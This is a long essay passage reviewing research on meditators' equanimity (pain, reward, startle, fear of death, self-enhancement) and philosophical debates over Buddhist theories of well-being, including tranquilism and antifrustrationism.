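Fourteen hours of practice is very little compared with the 40,000 or more that some monks have completed. If training produces equanimity, people like them should have it, and it should show in more than their self-reported happiness. They should feel pain but mind it less, and enjoy a reward without getting so eager for it beforehand. They should also be less afraid of death and less impressed with themselves than other people. The evidence that they mind pain less is fairly good, but studies have given little support to the predictions about death and self-importance.

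### Feeling pain and minding it

Pain researchers ask people to rate how intense a pain is and, separately, how unpleasant it is. The two ratings usually rise together, but a pain can be intense without being very unpleasant, just as a song can be loud without being annoying. Intensity corresponds roughly to the first of the Buddha's two arrows and unpleasantness to the second, although a pain may be unpleasant before anyone starts to grieve over it. If the comparison holds, trained meditators should give normal ratings for intensity and low ones for unpleasantness.

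Several small experiments have found that experienced meditators find pain less unpleasant, but no less intense, than novices do. In 2010 David Perlman and colleagues applied painful heat to long-term meditators and novices. While both groups practised open monitoring, noticing whatever came up without holding on to any of it, the long-term meditators rated the heat as less unpleasant than the novices did, but no less intense. When both groups concentrated on a single object instead, their ratings did not differ significantly.

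*Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief* summarises a similar result that Antoine Lutz and colleagues reported in 2013. They heated the left wrists of 14 experienced meditators and 14 people without meditation experience to as much as 49°C. Both groups rated the pain as similarly intense, but the meditators found it less unpleasant. *Mindfulness and Emotion Regulation* describes the same pattern in another team's study, in which the experts reported less unpleasantness while meditating.

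The most practised group, studied by Zorn and colleagues, consisted of 27 Buddhists. According to *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, they had meditated for an average of 41,357 hours, or about eight hours a day for 14 years. They too rated pain as less unpleasant than novices did, with no significant difference in intensity. *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain* adds that the best predictor of low unpleasantness, though not of intensity, was "cognitive defusion", the ability to treat a thought as a passing event rather than a fact. With this ability, Tom would find his toothache just as intense, but the thought "I can't stand this" would bother him less.

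The brain scans suggest that Lutz's expert meditators dreaded the heat less than novices did and paid more attention to it when it came. Before the heat, the experts had less activity in regions linked with anxiety. In one of these, the left anterior insula, people with more lifetime practice had less activity (r = −.63). During the pain, the experts had more activity than novices in a network that responds to important events. This is some evidence that their equanimity was neither numbness nor its near enemy, the calm of someone who hasn't understood what is happening.

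Some results do not fit the two arrows so well. *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief* reports Grant and Rainville's finding that Zen practitioners needed significantly more heat than other people of the same age to report the same level of pain. In a later study of an overlapping group, brain regions that register pain were less closely connected to regions that evaluate it, and the Zen practitioners with the weakest connections tolerated the most pain. One would expect this weaker connection if sensation had become separate from distress. But people who need more heat to feel the same pain may also be feeling less of the first arrow, the sensation itself. *Meditation reduces pain-related neural activity in the anterior cingulate cortex* describes a more extreme case, a yoga master whose sensory cortex responded very weakly or not at all when researchers fired a painful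 laser at his hand during meditation. Perhaps meditators can learn two different skills, one that makes pain easier to bear and another that reduces the sensation.

People who are naturally less bothered by pain may be more likely to keep meditating for decades. Temperament can't easily explain why Perlman's groups differed during one kind of meditation and not the other, but expectation might, because a Buddhist who has read about the two arrows knows which rating is supposed to be low. The pain in these experiments, such as a few seconds of heat on the wrist, was also harmless, and everyone knew it would stop, so bearing it is very different from bearing cancer.

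### The pull of money and juice

Under the decoupling definition of equanimity, experienced meditators should be less drawn to a pleasant prospect. Ulrich Kirk, Kirk Brown and Jonathan Downar tested this in 2015 by scanning 34 meditators and 44 other people during a game in which quick responses earned money. The meditators played as well as the others, but they had less activity in the caudate while waiting for a chance to win. The caudate is part of the striatum, a deep brain region that responds to expected rewards.

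The equal performance is encouraging because it suggests that people can try hard for something without being so excited about it. But when the money arrived, the meditators also responded less in a part of the prefrontal cortex that tracks value. The ideal calls for less craving, not less enjoyment, so this result is less welcome, although a small sum of money received in a scanner gives anyone little enjoyment. *The effects of an 8-week mindful eating intervention on anticipatory reward responses* points out that the researchers had no measurements from before the meditators took up meditation, so the groups may always have differed.

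Other experiments look at surprise. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward she expected:

prediction error = reward received − reward expected

If Omar expects a bonus of £100 and gets £300, the prediction error is +£200. If he gets nothing, it is −£100. Dopamine cells in the brain signal something like this error, and the brain uses the signal to learn what to expect next time. In *Mindfulness meditation modulates reward prediction errors in a passive conditioning task*, Kirk and Montague (2015) found that experienced meditators had smaller responses to both kinds of error than other people of the same age, as if good and bad surprises had less effect on them.

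That study has the usual problem of self-selection. The later *Short-term mindfulness practice attenuates reward prediction errors signals in the brain* avoids it by randomly assigning beginners to eight weeks of mindfulness training, an equally active control course or a single mindfulness session. After the eight-week training, people's brains responded less to pleasant surprises than those of people who took the control course, both for money and for a basic, consumable reward. But their posterior insula, a region that processes sensations from the body, responded more to the consumable reward, whether or not they had expected it.

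This is roughly what one would hope to see in the awakened person with the apple, who tastes it fully without being carried away. It also fits the distinction between wanting and liking. But the insula could register a taste more clearly without the person enjoying it more. A smaller prediction error also isn't always an advantage, because someone who is never surprised by a reward may be slow to learn where to find one.

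The mindful eating researchers found a narrower effect. After eight weeks, participants' midbrain responses to expected calories fell relative to their responses to expected money. These people had joined because they wanted to change how they ate. If the result is typical, reducing the desire for cake may do little to reduce the desire for a pay rise, and Omar would have to work on his attachment to his savings separately.

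### Jhāna in a brain scanner

According to the Pali canon, the first three jhānas are pleasant and the fourth contains equanimity but no pleasant feeling. Neuroscientists can't check this directly, but they can test whether a meditator's brain activity is more like that of someone feeling pleasure or someone at rest.

Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013), in *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, made the first attempt with a 53-year-old man who had practised for about 6,000 hours over 17 years. He clicked a mouse as he reached each jhāna. He had to leave out the first jhāna because it made his head move too much, and the scanner ran out of memory after the fifth. He compared the first to continuous orgasms, the second to opening a birthday present and finding exactly what he had wished for, and the third to the bliss after sex.

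The researchers were most interested in the nucleus accumbens, a small part of the striatum that responds to food, sex, music and money. Its activity rose steeply in the second jhāna, fell almost to its resting level in the third and was below that level in the fifth. The man was apparently stimulating his own reward system just by thinking. The brain areas for movement were less active than at rest, so he wasn't doing it by rocking his body. The areas for sight and hearing were also quieter, so he probably wasn't recalling happy scenes.

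The drop between the second and third jhānas is intriguing because the canon says that rapture ends there and pleasure remains. If the nucleus accumbens responds mainly to the thrill of getting something, like the rapture of Buddhaghosa's desert traveller, its activity should fall at about this point, even though the meditator still feels wonderful. But this region contributes to enjoyment as well as wanting, and the comparison depends on one session with one man. The medial orbitofrontal cortex, which is more closely tied to reported pleasure, was most active in the fourth jhāna, where the canon says there should be no pleasure. Hagerty and colleagues suspect that something may have distracted him.

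Twelve years later, Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) used a more powerful scanner to study 20 meditators with an average of about 20,500 hours of practice, in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*. For comparison, the meditators also recalled the events of the past week and counted down from 10,000 in fives. The researchers estimated activity from how closely signals from neighbouring points in the brain rose and fell together. As the meditators moved through the eight states, activity decreased at the front of the brain, including the orbitofrontal cortex, and in a brainstem region involved in arousal. It increased in areas towards the back that handle vision and other senses.

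The team then compared its scans with maps from published research on other mental activities. The scans of the jhānas resembled the maps for attention and planning and differed from those for emotion, mood, fear, stress and memories of one's own life. This contrast was stronger in deeper jhānas.

This looks much more like calm than pleasure. It seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which orbitofrontal activity was higher during jhāna than at rest, but the results may be compatible because the two teams measured activity differently and compared jhāna with different things. The meditators' ratings don't show whether they still felt bliss in the fourth jhāna, because Yang and colleagues asked for ratings of bliss only in the first two jhānas, contentment in the third and equanimity in the fourth.

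Scientists also have to take the meditator's word for which jhāna she is in. In a pilot for *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption*, researchers recorded experienced meditators' brain activity with EEG and found no clear signature for each jhāna, though none of those meditators would have claimed complete mastery. The patterns may be more consistent within one expert. *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation* reports good consistency in several brain networks over 27 scans of the same person.

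Jhāna probably starts as something like pleasure and becomes something like calm. The texts and the meditators both describe it this way, and the scans are consistent with it but add little proof. Hagerty and colleagues worry that someone who could produce joy at will might lose interest in getting an education or working for anything that takes years. But jhāna meditators say they need less effort over time to reach the same state, and they have reported no withdrawal symptoms when they stop.

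### One monk and a loud noise

In 2012 Robert Levenson, Paul Ekman and Matthieu Ricard published a case study of a Buddhist monk who had meditated for about 40 years. They startled him 24 times with a 115-decibel burst of noise. Sometimes he was practising "open presence", which is similar to open monitoring, and sometimes he was concentrating on one thing. At other times he was doing a distracting task or had no warning. His face and body reacted less when he was meditating than when he was distracted, and least during open presence.

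A single clear case can show that it is possible to soften the startle reflex by meditating. It can't show how many people could learn to do it, or whether 40 years of practice gave this monk the ability. His temperament doesn't explain the result, because the study compared him with himself. When the noise came without warning, most of his reactions were about the same as those of 12 other men his age. He seems to have had a skill he could use while meditating, rather than a permanently weaker startle reflex.

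*More Meditation, Less Habituation?*, a small study comparing groups, also suggests there is no permanent change. It measured how strongly noises startled 12 people who had never meditated, 12 who practised moderately and 12 who practised intensively. Average reactions to the first noise were 27.2, 28.5 and 29.3 on the study's scale, so the intensive meditators reacted at least as strongly as the other groups. Their reactions also faded less over the 36 noises, perhaps because they were still hearing each one with fresh attention.

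An equanimous person wouldn't necessarily startle less. Epictetus thought that even a wise man flinches. A flinch is over before there is time for craving or resistance. A better test is how quickly the person recovers, which *Self-awareness, self-regulation, and self-transcendence (S-ART)* proposes as an objective measure of equanimity. It cites one study in which people who had practised transcendental meditation for more than two years calmed down faster after something unpleasant, judging by the sweat on their skin.

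### Monks who fear losing a self they deny

Buddhist philosophers argue that people fear death because they believe in a lasting self that death will destroy. Someone who gave up this belief should have less to fear. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this argument on Tibetan monks and nuns in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. They also asked 30 senior Tibetan scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer.

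The monastics accepted the doctrine. They all rated how similar they would be in five years to their present selves at 0, on a scale from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"). When asked what helped them face death, 95% ticked the statement that no self stays the same over time anyway.

They were nevertheless much more afraid of losing the self than the other participants were. The researchers measured this fear with four items, such as "Dying 1 year from now frightens me because of the destruction of personality."

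| | Belief in an unchanging core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would always keep the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34% |
| Christian Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 26% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31% |
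| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | 1.53 | 2.23 | Not asked |

The last column comes from a question about generosity. People imagined having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger with the same disease. Most of the monastics said they would keep it even if the stranger would gain more than five years. Buddhist authors such as Śāntideva had predicted the opposite, because a person who sees that the self is an illusion should stop putting herself first.

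These are large differences in large samples, with 300 monastics answering the questions about fear and 240 answering the question about medicine. The monastics' overall fear of death, measured by their total scores for six kinds of fear, was similar to that of most other groups. Their unusual result was for fear of losing the self, which the doctrine is meant to remove.

Misreading the scale might explain part of this result. On the original form, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the numbers afterwards. If the monastics had read the scale backwards, their true average would be 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. But then their answers about other fears should have been backwards too, and lay Tibetans answered in the same language without signs of confusion. The monastics' answers to the question about medicine, which used a different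 format, were also consistent with their reported scores.

Nichols and colleagues think that the monastics believe the doctrine without having absorbed it. People remember a first kiss as something that happened to them, and philosophical training may not remove that impression, though it may remove confidence that the self continues into another life. Death would then threaten the only self a monk feels he has. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why nonreligious Americans, many of whom presumably expect death to be the end of them, were so much less afraid. The monastics also reported as much belief in life after death as the other religious groups did.

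The best defense of the ideal is that none of the participants were long-term meditators. Tibetan philosophers had long distinguished between a belief in the self learned from doctrines, which arguments can remove, and an innate sense of self that only prolonged meditation can remove. So this defense wasn't invented to explain away the data. It still needs testing, and Nichols and colleagues recommend asking highly experienced meditators the same questions.

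Even if the reply is right, the doctrine alone offers much less comfort than its followers believe. Almost all these monks and nuns said that not-self reassured them about death, but their other answers suggest it didn't. The medicine result is easier to question, since nobody had to give up real medicine. Some monastics may also have thought they could do more good with six months than an average stranger could with five years. They may also have been more honest than everyone else, though Nichols and colleagues see no good reason to think so.

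### Does practice quiet the ego?

Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, suspected that yoga and meditation might make people think more highly of themselves. People tend to care about whatever they practise and to overrate themselves at whatever they care about, so someone who practises humility may become proud of being humble.

Researchers followed 93 students from eight German yoga schools for 15 weeks. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the students answered questions after some of their classes and in weeks when they had gone at least 24 hours without yoga. The students gave 246 sets of answers after yoga and 231 without it. The researchers ran a similar second experiment with 162 meditators over four weeks, using a recorded loving-kindness meditation.

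After yoga, people's self-esteem was 0.29 standard deviations higher. They rated their own yoga further above the class average (0.15), though they already put themselves above average without doing yoga first. They also agreed more with grand claims about their goodness (0.21), such as "I am going to bring peace and justice to the world." These figures come from the experiments' online supplement, *Yoga and Meditation Boost Self-Enhancement*. The effect was no smaller in people with more years of yoga than in beginners. Meditation also raised self-enhancement overall.

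The finding has held up fairly well. *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement* repeated both experiments in Canada, with 97 yoga students and 300 university students, using plans registered in advance. Self-enhancement rose again, but the results did not clearly confirm that it rose because people had come to care more about the practice.

In *How Would the Buddha Rate on Rosenberg's Self-Esteem Scale?*, Lumma, Heidenreich and Michalak (2019) argue that the experiments measured the wrong thing, so the results may not show a bigger ego. A positive attitude towards oneself is compatible with a quiet ego, and people may rate themselves more highly after a class just because they are in a good mood or have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

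Two less publicised tests in Gebauer and colleagues' meditation experiment support this objection. In the first, people said how familiar they were with a list of terms, some of which were made up, such as "vipannana meditation". Anyone who claimed to know these was exaggerating. The second compared people's scores on a test of reading emotions with how well they thought they had done. Meditation had no significant effect on either kind of exaggeration. Both measures were new and not very reliable, so this isn't strong evidence that meditators stay realistic. But they were the only two that checked people's opinions of themselves against a known answer.

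Gebauer and colleagues also conclude that meditation improves well-being partly because it makes people think better of themselves. That would be an awkward alternative to the Buddhist explanation, which credits letting go. However, the yoga experiment measured well-being with a single question about self-esteem, so its result shows little more than that people who rate themselves highly have high self-esteem. The meditation experiment is better evidence because it also measured happiness, purpose and independence.

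Someone can think highly of herself without being very attached to that opinion. Kate might correctly believe that she is one of the fastest runners in her club, and not mind much when she stops being one. To find out whether meditators cling to their good opinion of themselves, researchers would have to give them evidence against it and see how they react.

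## Is freedom from craving a separate account of what makes a life go well?

Even if researchers found that experienced meditators cling less, they wouldn't have shown that clinging less makes a life better in itself, because it might be good only because clinging hurts. Philosophers call something intrinsically good if it is good for its own sake, and instrumentally good if it is good because of what it leads to. A hedonist could tell Ruth to stop craving the promotion she lost, but only as a way to feel better. On a separate Buddhist theory of well-being, freedom from craving would itself be what makes her life go well, whatever else it brought her.

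### What the texts leave open

Harris thinks that Buddhist texts don't settle which theory is right, because their authors did not clearly distinguish intrinsic from instrumental value. For example, they praise compassion without making clear whether it is good in itself or because it helps to end suffering. Calling nirvana the goal leaves the question open, since nirvana might be good because of how it feels, because people want it, or because of the virtues it contains.

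The texts do limit the form each theory can take. A Buddhist who thought that only mental states matter would value states free of craving and pain, and ignore most of the pleasures ordinary hedonists count. A Buddhist desire theorist would disregard wants that rest on the mistaken belief that passing things can satisfy people permanently. Harris expects this to leave little except the wish to become awakened or to awaken others. A Buddhist list theorist would list the virtues and perhaps freedom from suffering, but not a career or a family. Harris imagines a stressful job with a high salary that supports his children and his gifts to charity. On the strictest Buddhist view, the salary is bad for him because it keeps him in a situation that makes him suffer.

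He admits that the desire version has an awkward consequence. Suppose someone understood everything about craving and still wanted to be a film star. If her desire didn't come from any mistake, becoming one would make her life go better. A Buddhist can reply that nobody with that understanding would still want fame, but this is a prediction about people and doesn't follow from the theory.

Harris concludes that Buddhists can defend the monastic life without choosing a theory of well-being, since all three of his revised theories favour it. But they favour it only because he has removed from each whatever might favour a different life. Someone who doubts that family life is full of hidden suffering has no reason to accept the revisions.

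In *An Abhidharmic Theory of Welfare*, Hidalgo quotes a similar view from the philosopher Christopher Gowans, who wrote in 2016 that Buddhist thought contains "little that could be considered a philosophy of well-being". Gowans attributes this to Buddhism's practical purpose. He thinks Buddhism is compatible with objective list theories and with theories on which people do well by fulfilling their nature, but probably not with desire theories.

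Framarin and Harris (2021), in *Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts*, are more hopeful about desire theories. They draw on the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who said that the Buddha acted from compassion and not from desire. He added that even if compassion is a desire, it is a harmless one because it doesn't rest on a mistake. So a Buddhist desire theorist can say that satisfying a desire is good only if the desire is based on knowledge. Or she can say that satisfying any desire is good in itself, but that most desires do more harm than good in the end.

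Hedonists have the same two options. They can count only wholesome pleasures toward well-being, such as the pleasure of meditation, which the Buddha said was greater than anything King Bimbisāra enjoyed. Or they can count all pleasures and warn people about the consequences of some of them, as a doctor might warn a patient who enjoys smoking.

Hedonism looks like the simpler interpretation of Buddhist texts, which describe the round of rebirth as painful and urge people to escape it. A hedonist can take this at face value, whereas a desire theorist has to add that pain is bad because people want to avoid it. Framarin and Harris answer by imagining two doctors, one a hedonist and one a desire theorist, discussing a patient. Both would say that they must relieve her pain, and nobody could tell from this which theory either held. Buddhist texts often compare the Buddha to a doctor, and he may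 have had no more reason than these two to discuss why pain is bad.

### An argument for hedonism

Hidalgo thinks that at least one Buddhist tradition does imply a theory of well-being. Scholars of the Abhidharma, an early movement that systematised the Buddha's teaching, held that reality ultimately consists of *dharmas*, which are simple, short-lived qualities such as a particular patch of red or a moment of warmth. Anything with parts, including a person, is only a convenient way of talking about dharmas. Hidalgo argues as follows:

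1. Only dharmas ultimately exist.
2. Something can be intrinsically good only if it ultimately exists.
3. So only dharmas can be intrinsically good.
4. The only dharmas that could plausibly be intrinsically good are pleasant feeling tones.
5. So only pleasure is intrinsically good.

The second premise is surprising, because Abhidharma scholars accept that statements about pitchers and people can be "conventionally" true even though neither ultimately exists, and "friendship is good for people" might seem to be true in the same way. Hidalgo replies that using conventional truth to find out what well-being is would be circular, because we need to know what well-being is before we can say what is conventionally true. He counts a statement as conventionally true if it reliably leads to successful practice, and a practice as successful only if it promotes well-being. "Evil spirits cause disease"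 fails this test, because people who believe it may perform rites instead of getting vaccinated.

Hidalgo defends the fourth premise by elimination. Friendship requires persons, and a satisfied desire involves a person, a want and a fact that matches it, so neither is a simple quality. Attention and intention are simple enough, but they seem valuable only for what they help people do. That leaves pleasure, which seems good just because of how it feels. Hidalgo imagines a villain who implants a brain device that blocks all your pleasure but still lets you pursue your projects and look after your children. Almost everyone would agree that this device is terrible for you.

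The circularity depends on Hidalgo's definition of success. If a practice were successful whenever people achieved what they set out to do, conventional truth wouldn't depend on a theory of well-being. His argument may also undermine every theory of well-being, including hedonism. Such theories are about what is good for someone, but according to Abhidharma, no person ultimately exists. Hidalgo argues that wholes are unreal in response to critics who think that the overall shape of a life matters. But a life's total pleasure also belongs to a whole, so his hedonist would seem to have no real life whose pleasures could be added up.

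Hidalgo also uses not-self against Nozick's experience machine. People refuse to plug in partly because they want to be real agents with real qualities, such as courage. He says that these desires presuppose a self, so they go unmet outside the machine too. However, even if there are no selves, only kindness outside the machine can relieve another stream of painful feelings. A hedonist will reply that this difference affects the other person's well-being, not that of the person being kind.

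Hidalgo says that ancient Buddhists weren't hedonists. The Buddha ranked cessation as the highest pleasure, which a hedonist would find hard to accept. Cessation contains no pleasant feeling, so for a hedonist it would have no positive value in itself.

### Virtue and the bodhisattva in hell

Other scholars interpret Buddhism as closer to Aristotle, who thought that *eudaimonia*, or flourishing, consists of living virtuously over a whole life. *What Is Eudaimonia?*, a chapter in *Buddhism and Human Flourishing*, gives eudaimonia the same role in Western thought that enlightenment has in Buddhism. For Aristotle, courage and generosity are part of flourishing and not just ways to achieve it. Damien Keown argues similarly that nirvana consists of virtuous states that are valuable in themselves. If he is right, a person who becomes more compassionate is moving towards nirvana and already has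 a little of what makes it good.

In *The Bodhisattva's Brain* (2011), the philosopher Owen Flanagan gives an account of Buddhist flourishing without rebirth or other supernatural beliefs. He describes it as a stable serenity and contentment that comes from wisdom and virtue, so someone who got the same serenity from a pill would be missing something important. This fits Buddhaghosa's warning about the calm of a person who hasn't understood what he is looking at. But Flanagan's account makes freedom from craving only one part of a good life, alongside wisdom and compassion.

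Harris isn't convinced by Keown's argument, because Buddhists would praise the virtues just as warmly if they were only a means to end suffering.

Aristotle also thought that flourishing requires some luck, including reasonable health and good friends. He said that people who call a good man happy while he is being tortured are talking nonsense. Some Mahayana authors held an even more extreme view than the one he dismissed. Harris (2017), in *A Nirvana that Is Burning in Hell*, discusses a verse by Śāntideva in which bodhisattvas "dive into the Avīci hell like swans into a pool of lotuses". They go to Avīci, the worst of the Buddhist hells, to free the beings suffering there, and this fills them with joy. Harris thinks the image expresses a serious philosophical claim, that no physical pain, however bad, can stop a person of complete virtue from flourishing.

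He traces the claim to ideas in the Pali canon. One, familiar from the two arrows, is that deep suffering comes from how people react to pain, and that training can change their reaction. Another is that training can make kindness possible in any situation. The Buddha told his monks to feel goodwill even towards bandits who were sawing off their limbs. In a later tale, King Maitrābala feeds his own flesh to demons, and his joy in giving is so great that the pain can't disturb his mind. If pain matters very little and a virtuous person can be joyful anywhere, even hell need not make her life go badly.

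If pain is even slightly bad in itself, enough of it should outweigh any fixed amount of joy. So the Mahayana claim requires either that pain has no weight or that virtue matters so much more that no amount of pain could outweigh it. The early texts don't consistently support either view. As Harris points out, the Pali canon also includes accounts of highly advanced monks who killed themselves to escape pain. Experiments that apply a few seconds of heat to a meditator's wrist can't show how anyone would respond to the pain of Avīci.

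The claim is also hard to combine with Hidalgo's hedonism, because a hedonist has to count the bodhisattva's physical pain as bad for her, however cheerfully she bears it.

### The Jain who wants nothing

Jainism, another ancient Indian religion, presents a harder case for desire theorists than Buddhism does. Jains believe that a soul becomes omniscient only after it has destroyed its passions, and that after death the liberated soul enjoys infinite knowledge and bliss. The omniscient person may go on living and teaching for years without desire. Digambara Jains, one of the two main sects, say that such a teacher preaches without intending to, through a divine sound that comes from his body.

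The omniscient Jain wants nothing, so on a desire theory his life can't go well or badly, although Jains consider it the best life there is. A Buddhist desire theorist can point out that the Buddha still wanted to teach or to collect his daily alms, but the Jain ideal leaves no such wholesome desires to satisfy.

The Jain no longer wants to be free of desire, so a desire theorist can't easily say that his life is better because he got what he once wanted. If a six-year-old longs for a drum kit and someone gives him one when he is fifty and hates noise, his life has hardly improved. Even if the Jain's old desire counted, it would be only one satisfied desire, compared with the thousands that an ordinary person satisfies.

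Some desire theorists have a better reply. They define pleasure as a feeling that a person wants while she is having it. On this definition, a blissful person who wants nothing is impossible. But if bliss is only a way of feeling, as Hidalgo thinks, the Jain ideal makes sense and is a counterexample to desire theories, even if no Jain has ever reached it.

### Tranquilism

Lukas Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017) proposes that the value of an experience depends on how much craving it contains. He wrote the draft paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering. According to tranquilism, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for a person if, and only if, she has no craving to change it, and the stronger her craving, the worse the moment. Hedonists place experiences on a scale from bad through neutral to good, whereas Gloor's scale starts at perfect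 and only goes down.

A craving, in Gloor's sense, is a felt need for one's present experience to be different. People also have preferences, such as Ruth's preference for the senior post, which last even while they sleep. If Ruth is absorbed in a novel and not thinking about work, her lost promotion isn't making that moment worse. Getting what one craves doesn't matter either, as long as the craving ends. Gloor imagines someone at work who longs to be at the beach, but loses that longing when she gets into an enjoyable conversation with a colleague.

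To test the theory, Gloor asks us to imagine lying half-asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning. We learn that we could have the most intense pleasure of our lives if we got up and walked through the cold for a minute, but that we would forget it by the time we next woke up. He thinks it would be perfectly fine to stay in bed. Many people would probably agree, but this may be more because they would forget the pleasure than because of any theory about pleasure. More of them might get up if they could remember the experience for ever.

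He also finds support in pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people report feeling pain but are not bothered by it. If their pain isn't bad for them, it seems that ordinary pain is bad because we want it to stop. That would be good evidence about pain, but it wouldn't show that pleasure adds nothing to a life.

Gloor says that someone who is happily eating potatoes isn't missing anything, even if pizza would give her more pleasure. He argues similarly that greater joys, such as holding one's newborn child, matter to people partly because they fulfil a purpose or complete a long effort, and that they would lose much of their appeal if they were based on false memories. But Hidalgo's pleasure-blocking device is a problem for this view. If the villain adjusted it so that his victim never missed pleasure or craved anything else, then on tranquilism the device would not make her experiences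 worse and might even improve them.

Depression looks like another counterexample, because some depressed people are too apathetic to try to change anything. Gloor replies that they still badly want to feel different. This is true of many depressed people, but if someone's emotions had become so flat that she no longer minded her condition, her state would count as perfect on this account.

Gloor took tranquilism partly from Buddhism, but it counts only conscious cravings, whereas some Buddhist texts describe pleasure as containing a subtle dissatisfaction that people may not notice. Under tranquilism, all states without craving are also equally good. A meditator who felt no craving in the first jhāna could therefore not improve her experience by reaching the fourth, although the Buddha ranked the fourth higher.

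### Antifrustrationism and Ruth's ten wants

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends a similar view about preferences, which he calls antifrustrationism. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is no better than not having the preference. In his best-known example, somebody paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives a woman a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. She now has a satisfied preference, but it's hard to see what good this has done her. Fehige concludes that preferences matter only because they can be frustrated. This also explains why nobody seems to benefit from Parfit's harmless drug, which every morning gives people a strong desire they can always satisfy.

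A preference can be frustrated even if nobody feels the frustration. If Ruth wants her colleagues to respect her and they secretly laugh at her, Fehige can count this against her life, but Gloor can't count it as bad for her experience.

We can match a person's wants to the world by changing the world or by changing the wants. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Ann prefers an apple to a banana, and we could either give her the apple or make her prefer the banana. Training in non-attachment changes the wants, though it often removes a want instead of replacing it.

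Suppose Ruth has ten equally strong wants. Seven are met: good health, close friends, interesting work, happy children, a new car, a large garden and a reputation for being clever. Three are not: a promotion, a bigger house and an invitation to join an exclusive club. After years of training, she wants only good health, close friends, interesting work and happy children, and she still has them. She also still has the car, the garden and the reputation, but wouldn't mind losing them.

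| Measure | Before training | After training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants met | 7 | 4 | Worse |
| Wants met minus frustrated wants | 7 − 3 = 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 | No change |
| Share of wants met | 70% | 100% | Better |
| Frustrated wants | 3 | 0 | Better |

A desire theorist who counts only satisfied wants must say that the training made Ruth's life worse. But many desire theorists also count frustrated wants as bad. Heathwood (2022) argues in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* that this view is more plausible than its critics think, and Framarin and Harris include it in their definition of desire theory. If each frustrated want cancels one satisfied want, Ruth's score is 4 both before and after the training.

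The result depends on how much weight frustration gets relative to satisfaction. If each satisfied want adds *a* points and each frustrated want subtracts *b*, Ruth's score goes from 7*a* − 3*b* to 4*a*, a change of 3*b* − 3*a*. The training helps her if a frustrated want counts for more than a satisfied one, and harms her if it counts for less. In antifrustrationism *a* is zero, so the training helps.

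Someone who judged a life by the share of wants met would also call losing an unmet craving an improvement, but this measure gives strange results in other cases. A man who wants only a cup of tea, and has one, would be better off than a woman with 99 of her 100 wants met.

A Buddhist informed-desire theorist might say that the training did not directly improve Ruth's life. If she wanted the other six things only because she mistakenly expected them to satisfy her permanently, those wants never counted. The four wants that did count were met both before and after the training. The training could still help her indirectly by keeping her from giving up time with her friends for the promotion.

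The table leaves out facts that matter to the other theories. A tranquilist would ask how often Ruth actually craved the bigger house and whether she still craves anything. A hedonist would ask how she feels, and whether she enjoys her garden as much now that she doesn't need it. A list theorist would notice that she has the same friends, health and work as before, and might add that she has become wiser.

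### Would it be better to want nothing, or not to exist?

If fewer frustrated wants are always better, why should Ruth keep her last four wants? Without them, she would have no satisfied or frustrated wants, so she would score 0 on the first two measures in the table, which is worse than 4. Her share of wants met would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero. Only her count of frustrated wants would be perfect, at zero, but it would also be zero if she had never been born.

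Antifrustrationism faces a serious objection. A woman could live a long and happy life and get everything she ever wanted except a trip to Venice. She would have one frustrated want, so antifrustrationism implies that it would have been better for her never to have existed. Most people would think her life was worth living despite the missed trip.

Tranquilism has a similar implication, because nobody craves anything while unconscious. Gloor accepts that dreamless sleep and non-existence are as good as the best experiences. He also accepts that an empty world is better, in terms of well-being, than one with a great many happy people and a few who suffer. He defends this with Epicurus's argument that death can't be bad for us, since we don't exist when it comes. Critics answer that death is bad because it deprives people of good experiences. On tranquilism, though, experiences have no positive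 value to lose.

His main reply is that tranquilism covers only the value of experiences. People also have goals, and a moral theory can give weight to these too. Someone who wants to go on living therefore has a claim to do so, even if her death would prevent some craving. This reply makes the theory much less alarming but also less complete, because if finishing a novel or raising a child is good for a person in its own right, freedom from craving is only part of what makes her life go well.

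Gloor also cites the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's proofs that every theory about which populations are best has some implications that seem wrong. So a strange implication isn't enough to refute tranquilism. But it is still hard to accept that a few people's suffering makes an otherwise happy world worse than an empty one.

Some critics think Buddhism has the same problem. The title of Baker's *Is Buddhism without rebirth ‘nihilism with a happy face’?* comes from a monk's remark that Buddhism becomes nihilism if people stop believing in rebirth. If life is suffering and death simply ends it, death seems to achieve what Buddhists seek through a lifetime of practice. Baker replies that Buddhists need not believe that life is bad overall, and separates two claims that would make Buddhism pessimistic.

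One claim is that any experience containing dukkha is bad on balance. To show why a Buddhist can reject this, Baker describes a walk beside a lake. The sun breaks through the clouds, and the walker feels uplifted and glad to be alive. Part of her mind may still want brighter colours or sweeter birdsong, and the view won't last. So her experience contains some dukkha, but it is still good, just as a great novel with one misprint is still great.

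The other claim is that dukkha outweighs the good in every unawakened life. Baker argues that if single experiences can be good on balance, then with enough luck a whole life can be too. The gods in Buddhist scriptures, for example, are unawakened and will eventually die, but they enjoy abundant happiness while they live.

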